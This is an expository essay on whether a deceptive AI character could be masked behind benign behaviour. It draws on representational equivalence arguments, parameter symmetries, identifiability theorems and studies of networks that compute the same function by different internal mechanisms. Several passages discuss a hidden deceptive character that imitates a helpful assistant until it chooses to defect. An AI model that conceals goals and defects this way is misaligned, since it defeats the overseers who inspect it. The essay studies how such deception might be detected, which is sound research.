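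In Anderson's framework, a theory of the mind has three processes. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns that representation into another. Decoding, D, turns the result into a response, which is therefore D(T(E(S))). Now let f be a one-to-one function that translates each of these representations into a different format, and let f⁻¹ translate it back. A rival theory can use the new format, J, with these processes:

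E\*(S) = f(E(S))

T\*(J) = f(T(f⁻¹(J)))

D\*(J) = D(f⁻¹(J))

The rival's response is D(f⁻¹(f(T(f⁻¹(f(E(S))))))). Each f⁻¹ undoes the f next to it, which leaves D(T(E(S))), the same response as before.

Two systems can multiply numbers in different ways and always give the same output. To multiply 8 by 4, one system might represent the numbers as they are and multiply them. Another might represent them by their base-2 logarithms, 3 and 2, add these to get 5, and convert the result back to 2⁵ = 32.

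Anderson argued that timing doesn't help tell theories apart either. In an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, people saw a tilted letter and said whether it was normal or a mirror image. They took longer when the letter was further from upright. In a picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates it in small steps until the letter is upright. Anderson sketched a rival theory in which the mind holds a list of the letter's lines and angles and changes the angle of the whole letter in equally small steps. If a step takes the same time in both theories, they predict the same reaction times. Anderson defended the small steps in the rival theory against the objection that a stored number could change in one jump, arguing that slow change is no more arbitrary for a number than for a picture.

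Pylyshyn replied that every science faces this problem. With enough changes to the laws of physics, one could reconcile every observation with a flat earth, but nobody concludes that the earth's shape is unknowable. A good theory has to explain many observations with few adjustable assumptions, and most of the rivals that Anderson's method generates would not. Pylyshyn also argued that psychologists can establish more than weak equivalence by treating some behavior, such as reaction times, as evidence of how the process works. A model that merely calculated the right reaction time and output it with the answer would not explain why people take that long.

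Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. Hayes-Roth alleged five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, which the proof does need. If one system stores a whole picture and another stores only a list of the objects in it, many pictures correspond to the same list. No function can recover the picture from the list, so the second system may fail at tasks that the first can do. Anderson states the invertibility condition openly and thinks that the main rival theories of imagery meet it.

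Anderson accepted that physiological evidence could settle the question if someone could watch a brain operate on pictures or statements, but he thought such evidence was unlikely. Neural network researchers, by contrast, can record every activation, but they still have to work out what the activations represent.

The theorem also poses less of a problem for claims about character than for claims about representation. Anderson sympathized with readers who saw almost no meaningful difference between two theories when every step in one corresponds to a step in the other. Similarly, a network that stores a benign character's aims in an unusual format is still benign. A deceptive character would presumably involve steps with no counterpart in a benign one, such as working out what a helpful assistant would say and then checking whether it is time to stop imitating one.

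### What it takes to implement a computation

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which computation a physical system carries out. The philosopher John Searle denied this, and argued that under a suitable interpretation his wall implements the word processor WordStar. Putnam gave a more detailed argument in 1988, which we can apply to a rock. Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states in four successive minutes, p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, are all different. If "A" means p₁ or p₃, and "B" means p₂ or p₄, then the rock goes through A, B, A and B during those minutes, just as the machine does. If that were enough to implement a computation, any network would implement both a benign computation and a deceptive one, and examining its internals could not tell us which of the two it was really carrying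 out.

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, replies that a rock does not implement a computation just because its states can be labelled to match. A system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Whenever the machine's table has a transition from state A to state B, the system would have to go to B if it were in A, even if it never enters A. The rock only passed through four states in a row, and the labels were chosen afterwards to fit.

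The requirement is far stricter when states have parts. Chalmers considers a computation with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, and requires each component to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. This gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and the system must reliably go from each one to the right next state. A wall has essentially no chance of meeting this condition. Chalmers concedes that one can repair Putnam's argument for machines that have no inputs and whose states have no parts, but concludes that such machines are a poor model of the mind.

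On this account, whether a system implements a given computation is an objective question, but a system can implement many at once, as a laptop does when it runs a clock and a text editor. A network may therefore have no single "real" computation. To show that it implements a particular one, researchers need to know what it would do in states it isn't currently in, which they can find out by altering its activations.

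Chalmers argues that most mental properties depend on causal structure, so two systems with the same fine-grained structure have the same mental states, except for states that depend on the environment. It doesn't follow that two systems with the same mental states have the same structure, and Block's Martians seem to be a counterexample, since their minds resemble ours but work by different mechanisms. Chalmers also accepts that two systems with different mental states can have the same behavioral dispositions, which is what the masked hypothesis requires.

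The account is least clear when a network has a deceptive character but no input puts the network into a state that leads to defection. Chalmers treats it as an unimportant detail that one need not match physical states a system can't reach from certain starting points, but this detail matters a great deal here. If we ignore unreachable states, our description of the network leaves out the character's readiness to defect. If we include them, we might call a network deceptive because of what it would do in a state that only a researcher could produce by tampering with it.

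## Different weights that compute exactly the same function

A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every possible input. The simplest symmetries only reorder or rescale parts of the network. If networks that match on every input were always reordered or rescaled copies of each other, a deceptive character that matched a benign one on every input would have to use the same mechanism. Mathematicians have proved something like this condition for certain networks, but the proofs exclude networks with redundant parts, and large models probably have many such parts.

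### Swapping and rescaling units

Suppose a network computes 2·ReLU(3x) + 5·ReLU(x − 1). It has two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. Swapping them changes where the weights are stored in memory but doesn't change the sum. Three units have 6 possible orders, and 1,000 units have more than 10²⁵⁶⁷.

Rescaling, as in the change from ReLU(x) to 10·ReLU(0.1x) in network A, works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c. Here the unit in the first term has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing weight changes the term from 2·ReLU(3x) to ReLU(6x), which is the same function. A negative factor wouldn't work, because ReLU(−6x) is zero wherever ReLU(6x) is positive.

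Other nonlinear operations have other symmetries. Many older networks used tanh, an S-shaped function that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output, so 2·tanh(3x) = −2·tanh(−3x), but doubling its input doesn't double its output. A layer of three tanh units, which can be ordered in 6 ways, therefore has 2³ × 6 = 48 equivalent settings, while even one ReLU unit has infinitely many.

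### Attention and internal coordinates

Most language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads carry information from one token's list of numbers to another's. A head multiplies one token's list by a matrix (a grid of weights) to get a "query", and another token's list by a second matrix to get a "key". It then multiplies the query and key number by number and adds up the products to get a score. The higher the score, the more the head copies from the second token to the first. Two other matrices, called value and output, determine what it copies.

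Many different queries and keys give the same score. If the query is (3, 1) and the key is (2, 4), the score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. Doubling the query's first number and halving the key's gives (6, 1) and (1, 4), which also score 10. Adding the original query's second number to its first and subtracting the original key's first number from its second gives (4, 1) and (2, 2), which score 10 too. In general, we can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and compensate for it in the keys. The same is true of the value and output matrices. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore describes each head by two products, query times key and value times output, which these changes don't affect.

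*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) compares an attention head to a single unit that can be transformed by a whole matrix, rather than one scale factor, without changing the function. If queries and keys have 64 numbers each, the matrix has 64² = 4,096 adjustable entries.

Many current models have less freedom to change their weights without changing the function, because they use rotary position encoding. This method rotates each pair of numbers in a query or key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the score reflects how far apart two tokens are. Changes that mix numbers from different pairs no longer cancel, because a rotation comes between the query matrix and the key matrix. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, under mild conditions, the only changes to a head's queries and keys that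 still preserve the function are rotating and rescaling within each pair. If each query and key has 64 numbers, this cuts the number of adjustable quantities from 4,096 to 64.

In some transformers, the list of numbers for each token has no fixed axes either. These models normalize the list only by its overall size, a step called RMSNorm. Their output stays the same if one rotates every list in the same way, so that (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), for example, and adjusts every matrix that reads from the list or writes to it. A feature that used to occupy one position may then be spread over thousands.

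Units with a ReLU don't allow such rotations, because ReLU acts on each number separately. ReLU turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). But if we first rotate (3, −4) to (5, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (3, −4).

### When the function determines the weights

The harder problem is the converse, whether two networks that compute the same function must have the same weights up to such changes. In *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map*, Héctor Sussmann (1992) proved that if two minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, they have the same number of units and differ only in the order and signs of those units. A network is minimal if no network of the same kind with fewer units computes the same function. This rules out networks in which a unit has no effect on the output, a unit outputs the same number for every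 input, or two units always receive equal or opposite inputs.

*Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) gives an elementary proof of a result of this kind. The proof flips signs in one network so that any units the two networks share have the same incoming weights and biases. Subtracting one network from the other then leaves a sum of tanh terms that is zero for every input. Tanh terms can't cancel unless their inputs are constant or match up to sign, so every unit must have a match in the other network with the same outgoing weights.

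If two tanh networks agree exactly on a small region, they agree everywhere, because the functions they compute are analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Therefore, no two tanh networks can behave exactly like networks A and B, which agree for every x above −1 and differ below it, but two tanh networks could come extremely close.

*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) extended the result to tanh networks with many layers, under stronger conditions. The constant that each unit adds to its input must be nonzero and differ in absolute value from the others in its layer. All weights must be nonzero, and the ratio between certain weights must not equal a fraction with a small denominator. Weights chosen at random meet these conditions with probability 1.

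ReLU networks need a different argument, based on the places where the function changes slope. In a network with two inputs, every input is a point on a plane. Each first-layer unit switches on along a straight line, which forms a crease in the function. A second-layer unit produces a crease that bends where it crosses a first-layer crease, because the second-layer unit's input changes slope there. The bends therefore show which units come first, and the change of slope across each crease gives information about the weights. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), David Rolnick and Konrad Kording turned this into a procedure for recovering the weights up to the order and scaling of the units. The procedure requires every relevant crease to be visible in the output, and the creases of any two units in adjacent layers to cross.

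Later theorems identified architectures in which the function can determine the weights, up to the order and scale of the units. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (2020), Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert considered networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, with at least two units in the input layer and in each hidden layer. They proved that these networks have a region of weight settings whose only equivalents come from reordering and rescaling units, leaving aside special coincidences. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick showed in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) that such settings also exist when no hidden layer is narrower than the input.

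Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, required only that the input layer and each hidden layer have at least two units, and they also ruled out the special coincidences. The function of such an architecture can therefore vary in as many independent ways as there are weights and constants, minus one for each hidden unit, because each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and one output has 15 weights and constants and four hidden units, so its function can vary in 11 independent ways.

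These theorems guarantee that such a region exists, but it may be small. Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common such weights are by drawing 5,000 random weight settings for each of several small architectures. For each setting, they measured how many independent ways small changes to the weights could alter the output. A number below the maximum suggests a hidden symmetry, one beyond reordering and rescaling.

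| Units per layer | Networks at the maximum, depth 4 | Networks at the maximum, depth 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries become more common with depth and rarer with width. Commercial language models are much deeper and wider than these networks, and their weights come from training, so the percentages can't be extrapolated to them.

For transformers, Tran and colleagues state theorems about a single attention layer. One requires that the four matrices of every head have full rank, which roughly means that none of their capacity is wasted, and that no two heads in a layer have the same query–key product. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and their weights differ only by the order of the heads and the matrix changes described above. The theorem for rotary encoding has similar conditions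 but allows fewer changes. Tran and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

### Network C

Network B gives 1 for every x below −1, where network A gives −x. Adding one more unit to B removes this difference:

C(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1)

The new unit outputs 0 when x is above −1. Below −1 it outputs −x − 1, which raises B's output from 1 to −x. Network C therefore gives the absolute value of every number, as A does, but with three units instead of two. Two of its units switch on or off at x = −1. The slope of −ReLU(x + 1) changes from 0 to −1 there, and the slope of ReLU(−x − 1) changes from −1 to 0. These changes cancel, so the output has no bend at −1.

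The cancellation would work at any other point too. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the following network gives the absolute value of x for every number t:

2·ReLU(x) + t − ReLU(x + t) + ReLU(−x − t)

Network C is the case t = 1. Changing t changes the weights in a way that reordering or rescaling can't reproduce, so C's function doesn't determine its weights. The output stays the same as t shrinks gradually from 1 to 0, but at 0 the terms 2·ReLU(x) and −ReLU(x) merge into one, leaving network A.

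The conditions of the uniqueness theorems exclude redundant networks like C. C isn't minimal, and the procedure for recovering weights needs creases that show in the output. C also depends on an exact coincidence, so a small random change to one weight in the pair would almost certainly create a visible bend.

Other redundancies persist when the weights change slightly. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so if h is one of them, a unit in the next layer that computes ReLU(−h − 1) always outputs 0, and would still do so if its weights changed slightly. Grigsby and colleagues describe further cases. If two units in adjacent layers are never active at the same time, the weight between them has no effect. A later layer may remove distinctions that earlier layers made. A layer's activations may also all lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the layer has units, so that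 many settings of the next layer's weights give the same result.

Removing redundant units doesn't always make the weights unique. Grillo and Montúfar proved that many deep ReLU architectures have a region of minimal networks with hidden symmetries. Their construction includes two units that are always active, both of which the network needs. If they output p and q, one could change the first to output p + q and have the next layer subtract q. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the network would still compute the same function.

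Attention heads can also be redundant. One head can be split into two that attend to the same tokens, one producing α times the original output and the other 1 − α times. If α is 3, the second head produces −2 times the original output and seems to cancel part of what the first head contributes. The condition that no two heads share a query–key product excludes such splits.

### Relabeling or a different computation

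One can call a difference between two networks a relabeling if, at each layer, fixed linear formulas convert each network's activations into the other's for every input. Reordering, rescaling, the matrix changes inside attention heads and the rotations of token lists all meet this condition. They are practical examples of Anderson's translations between formats, with the rest of the system adjusted to compensate.

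To count as a finding about a network's computation, a claim should stay true when the units are renumbered or their outputs rescaled. "Unit 17 outputs 24" fails this test, because the same unit could be number 5 and output 12. Claims about what a linear probe can detect hold up better. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a network's activations to read off some property of the input. If a linear formula converts the activations, another linear formula can convert the probe so that its readings stay the same. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses this freedom to change coordinates to work out which structure different networks with the same behavior share, and how probes can find it.

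By this test, C is not a relabeling of A. Adding and subtracting C's activations and a constant gives both of A's, since ReLU(−x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 1. But no linear formula turns A's activations into ReLU(x + 1), which bends at −1, where both of A's are straight. The two networks still match if we describe them only as "taking the absolute value", but C's units introduce extra bends at −1 that cancel in the output.

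Even minimal networks can differ by more than labels. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives this pair, with inputs x and y:

ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6

ReLU(2 − x − y) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

Both networks compute the same function, and each needs all three of its units because the function has three creases. When x and y are both 0, the first network's units output 0, 0 and 0, the second's output 2, 1 and 1, and both networks return −6. When x and y are both 0.5, the first network's units again output only zeros, but the second's output 1, 1.5 and 1.5. No formula could therefore recover the second network's activations from the first's, since the same three zeros would have to give two different results. This shows that two networks can carry different information in their activations even when they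 compute the same function and have no redundant units.

Ramakrishnan presents the pair as a counterexample to a lemma in the paper by Grigsby and colleagues. Such pairs are exceptional because their incoming weights must sum to exactly zero. Ramakrishnan also proves that any ReLU network with one hidden layer is arbitrarily close to a network whose only symmetries are reordering and rescaling.

The order of steps can differ too. Grillo and Montúfar discuss the function min(0, max(y − x + 1, −y)), which has three creases that meet at a point. For each crease, they give a network that produces it in the first layer and the other two in the second. Given x = 5 and y = 1, one of these networks computes 5 and 1 in its first layer and 3 and 2 in its second. Another computes 2 and 0 in its first layer and 1 in its second. Both return −1. This freedom in the order also depends on a coincidence in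 the weights. Without one, the bends in the creases show which crease was produced in the earlier layer.

### What this means for a large model

If the uniqueness theorems applied to whole language models, any network that gave the same probabilities as a benign one on every input would be a relabeled copy of it. Relabeling changes nothing that could plausibly matter to character, so a deceptive character could not match a benign one on every input.

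The theorems don't apply to full language models, because they cover only parts of a transformer and assume that two networks give the same output for every list of real numbers in some region. A language model receives only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Giving the same output for every sequence of tokens is a weaker condition, although there are so many sequences that it may be almost as restrictive in practice. The theorems also require the outputs to match exactly, so two models whose probabilities match to nine decimal places could still have unrelated weights, even though no realistic test could tell the models apart.

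Approximate agreement matters because most redundancy in large networks is probably approximate. In an attention layer with 12 heads of the usual size and no rotary encoding, the matrix freedoms account for only about 4% of the weights. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) estimates that about 90% of the parameters in some plain attention networks have "meaning". Work on lottery tickets, which are small subnetworks that can be trained to do about as well as the whole network, suggests 10–20%. The gap is unsurprising, since a weight can affect the output slightly without being necessary for good performance.

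Tran and colleagues tested whether separately trained transformers are close to being relabelings of each other. They aligned two networks by their known symmetries and then blended their weights in different proportions. If the networks were relabelings, alignment would make them identical and every blend would work equally well. The blends worked about as well as the originals when only the first attention layer had been trained separately. When the whole model had been trained separately, this held only for small datasets, not for language models trained on collections such as WikiText-103. Those language models may differ by more than a relabeling, or the alignment may have missed a better match. There is generally no way to prove that an alignment is the best possible.

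A large network can therefore contain internal activity that cancels before it reaches the output, like the pair of units in C. Some of that activity could in principle belong to a deceptive character that never shows, but redundancy alone doesn't make this likely. Training adjusts weights according to their effect on the output, so it doesn't directly reward building such machinery. Many developers also penalize large weights, which works against units that merely cancel. A's four squared weights sum to 4, while C's six sum to at least 8 under any rescaling, even without counting the constants.

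## Trained networks that give the same answers by different methods

Networks A and C were designed to compute the same function by different steps, but ordinary training can also produce such networks. The best-studied examples are small networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Addition modulo p takes two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, adds them, and subtracts p if the result is p or more.

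### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon answered those pairs correctly by memorizing the answers, but it failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also answered nearly all the other pairs correctly. The network therefore gave the same answers to the training pairs by two methods at different times, and the change showed only in its answers to the other pairs.

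The later method treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, neighboring hours are 30° apart, so we can put hour t at the point (cos(30t°), sin(30t°)). To add 1 and 3, the network starts from their points, (0.87, 0.5) and (0, 1), and combines them with two standard identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

This gives (0.87 × 0 − 0.5 × 1, 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1), or (−0.5, 0.87), which is the point for 4. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and this one. The answer 4 scores 1, its neighbors 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side, scores −1.

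If the 113 numbers were in order around a single circle, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network avoids this by using five circles with the numbers in different orders. On one circle, each number is 14 places from the next, so an answer that is 1 too high scores only 0.71. An answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998 there, but it scores −0.99 on another circle, where each number is 35 places from the next. When the network adds the scores from all five circles, the right answer has a clearly higher total than any other.

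Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies that define these circles reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other frequencies slightly improved it.

### Adding by averaging

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and described another, the Pizza, in networks that add modulo 59. The Pizza also represents the two numbers as points on a circle, but it averages the points instead of adding their angles.

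The average of the points for 1 and 3 is (0.43, 0.75), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 2 o'clock. For 6 and 10, which also add up to 4, the average lies in the opposite direction, toward 8 o'clock. The averages of all pairs that add up to 4 lie on one line through the center. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

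To find the answer, the network has to work out which line the average is on, whichever side of the center it falls. Absolute values can do this. In a simplified version of the method, a network with the average (x, y) computes:

α = |x| − |y|

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

For (0.43, 0.75), this gives (−0.32, 0.61), which points in almost the same direction as 4 on the circle. If the network scores each answer c by α × cos(30c°) + β × sin(30c°), then 4 scores 0.69, 3 scores 0.61 and 5 scores 0.58. The trained networks use a more complicated combination of absolute values that works similarly.

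The methods need different operations. The Clock multiplies a function of one number by a function of the other, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, each of which can be computed by two ReLU units, as in network A.

They also produce different scores. If w is the angle between neighboring numbers on a circle, the score of answer c is approximately:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

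Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the average's distance from the center. It makes the score depend on how far apart the two numbers are, as these sums on a 12-hour clock show.

| Sum | Clock's score for the right answer, 4 | Pizza's score for the right answer, 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 6 + 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 + 11 | 1 | 0 |

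The Pizza fails on 5 + 11 because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their average is the center of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is also the center, but their sum is 8, so the center doesn't determine the sum. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

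### Telling the methods apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, which doesn't depend on the input. They measured how each network's output scores respond to small changes in the two input points. In the Pizza method, only the sum of the points matters, so moving either point has the same effect. In the Clock method, the effect of moving one point depends on the position of the other. The similarity between the effects of moving each point, where 1 means identical, was 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary one.

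Another measure is how far the score of the right answer depends on anything other than the difference between the two numbers. A value of 0 would mean that it depends only on the difference. The value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary network. When all but one circle was removed from the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed for the differences that the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

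When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, the networks switched fairly sharply from one method to the other. A few seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others, and many used neither. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers, and under 12% of their deeper ones, had it by their strict criterion. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and nobody had worked out how those networks add.

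Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible input pairs, so researchers can test them all. A Clock network and a Pizza network that always answer correctly are functionally equivalent if the software reports only the highest-scoring answer. If it also reports the scores, researchers can tell the networks apart without examining their internals, because the Pizza network's scores depend on the difference between the two input numbers. A language model's scores determine the probabilities of its replies. A deceptive character that differed from a benign one as the Pizza differs from the Clock would therefore not be perfectly masked, because the difference would be detectable in those probabilities.

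### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 question whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of a more general algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number from 0 to 90 has remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number in the range is on both lists.

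Each circle in a network does something similar but less exact. In the network that adds modulo 113, one circle gives high scores to the right answer and to the answers 8 above and 8 below it, and another circle rules those two out. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. They also proved that the number of circles a network needs for the right answer to score clearly highest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p.

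They don't deny that Clock and Pizza circuits can differ in detail. They compare them to a standard graph search algorithm, which is the same algorithm however the program stores its list of nodes. On this account, the two methods match at a coarse level of description but differ at a finer one, which is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' findings.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, doesn't arise naturally in training. They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and looked at the values entering the ReLU units. If attention had already added the angles, all pairs of inputs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle. Instead, the pairs filled a disc in both networks, as expected if each network had added the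 points for the two inputs. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each network.

They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most strongly. The patterns for ordinary and constant attention differed only slightly, but the difference was statistically significant.

These results don't remove the difference in the output scores, which Zhong and colleagues measured directly. They can also be at least partly reconciled with the account of Nanda and colleagues, who found the sines and cosines of a + b in the outputs of the ReLU units and said that attention and those units computed them together. A network could do this by adding the points first and doing the remaining computation in the ReLU units. The finding is most directly evidence against the claim that attention alone does the multiplication.

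Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a type of network that receives the two points side by side instead of added together. Its first layer arranged the pairs on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four directions. The researchers count the torus and the disc as one family because adding coordinates turns the torus into the disc. But the pairs (1, 3) and (3, 1) share a point on the disc but not on the torus, so no formula can recover the torus from the disc. The two types of network are therefore not relabelings of each other, even though they give the same answers.

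### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that produce the same image. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its color, so the image shows the network's output at every point it covers. One can also draw the activity of each internal unit as an image.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the most interesting ones, and the software made altered copies of the networks behind them for the next round. Over many rounds, users arrived at a skull that nobody had set out to draw. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in standard layers without changing its computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random starting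 weights, to match the skull's colors at 65,536 points, and the two skulls look identical.

The networks differ a great deal inside. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, none of the 12 layers before the output is symmetric, and the units contain irregular patterns that don't look like parts of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's organization a unified factored representation. They call the copy's a fractured entangled representation because it splits one fact, such as the skull's symmetry, into pieces and mixes them with unrelated ones.

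Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made one eye wink, and the result was still a skull. In the copy, changing a weight distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder apple network only swung the stem from side to side, while weights in the copy that changed the apple's size also changed the stem. The published examples were selected to show each network at its best, but Kumar and colleagues released the full set.

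Kumar and colleagues tested whether the copy is just as orderly in different internal coordinates. They changed its weights in random directions, which favors no particular coordinates, and the copy still produced meaningless distortions. Copies built only from ReLU units were also disorderly. In the ReLU-only skull copy, the irregular patterns cancel before they reach the output, much like the extra pair of units in network C.

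This case is stronger than modular addition in one respect, because the outputs themselves match, not only the top-scoring answers. But the match is approximate, since gradient descent reduced the copy's average error only until the two pictures looked the same, which leaves room for tiny differences in color, and the training covered only a grid of points. The experiment therefore shows that two networks can agree closely on a large set of inputs while being organized very differently inside, but it doesn't show this for networks that compute exactly the same function. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent under observation but not under intervention.

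Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. They report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers three times out of three, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. Later models don't make this mistake, but their answers alone don't show whether they now use a single procedure for all objects or have learned enough separate ones.

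They also call the copied skull an "imposter". The word doesn't imply deception here, since neither network has aims to hide. An AI assistant could be sincere and still have a mechanism just as disorderly.

### What the function leaves free

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied a kind of network simple enough that mathematicians can list every internal arrangement that solves a task. These networks are linear, with two layers of weights and no ReLU or other nonlinear operation. The first matrix, W₁, turns the input x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and the second, W₂, turns those into the output W₂h. Only the product W₂W₁ affects the output, so many pairs of matrices give the same function.

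Suppose a network must return the first of two input numbers, x₁, and ignore the second, x₂. The simplest network has one hidden unit that holds x₁ and passes it on. Another has two hidden units, which hold x₁ + x₂ and x₂, and subtracts the second from the first. Both networks return x₁ for every input, but they differ by more than a relabeling, because the second also stores x₂, which can't be recovered from the first network's hidden unit.

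Braun and colleagues derived formulas for all the solutions to any such task. Without further requirements, the hidden layer can take almost any form that keeps the information needed to produce the output. In one example, they trained a network to place items in a hierarchy, like a family tree, and chose weights that made the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant. The network still solved the task perfectly, although the similarities between items in the hidden layer were unrelated to the hierarchy.

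They went on to ask which requirements would tie the hidden layer to the task again. Tolerating noise in the weights does, but doing well on new data and tolerating noise in the inputs do not, since those two depend only on the product of the matrices. Suppose the two networks above receive x₁ = x₂ = 1, and every weight has a small independent random error with variance σ². The first network has three weights, counting the zero weight from x₂, and each error shifts the output by its own amount, so the output's variance is about 3σ². The second has six weights. Errors in its two output weights are multiplied by hidden values of 2 and 1, so they contribute about 4σ² + σ². The other four weights contribute about 4σ², which brings the total to about 9σ².

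Similarly, solutions with the smallest possible sum of squared weights can differ from one another in their hidden layer only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves the similarities between items unchanged. The solutions least affected by noise in the weights also differ from one another only in this way, but their similarities between items can differ from those of the smallest-weight solutions.

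Since many developers penalize large weights, this result gives some reason to expect networks with the same function to resemble each other inside. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, such a penalty removed the memorized answers after the network had learned to add. But the result holds only at the exact minimum. A hidden unit that holds 0.01 × x₂ but does not affect the output adds only 0.0001 to the sum of squared weights. A network very close to the minimum can therefore still hold information it never uses.

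Nonlinear networks can also give the same answers with different hidden activations. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network to recognize handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. Its answers on the training images stayed the same, but the adjustment didn't have to preserve its probabilities or its answers to other images. In a stricter test, they used only changes that preserve the function exactly, such as duplicating units or adding units that don't affect the output. These changes could also make the similarities between hidden activations unrelated to the task, and most of the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the original when noise was added to the weights.

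### Evidence that networks converge

All these results concern what is possible, or what happens in small networks. But large networks trained in different ways are often similar inside. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they are converging on one shared statistical model of the world.

One way to compare two networks is to check whether the same items have similar activations in both. For example, for each photo in a collection, one could list the ten other photos whose activations are closest to that photo's in each network. If the two lists have three photos in common, the score for that photo is 0.3, and the networks' alignment is the average score over all the photos. This measure works even if the networks differ in size or design.

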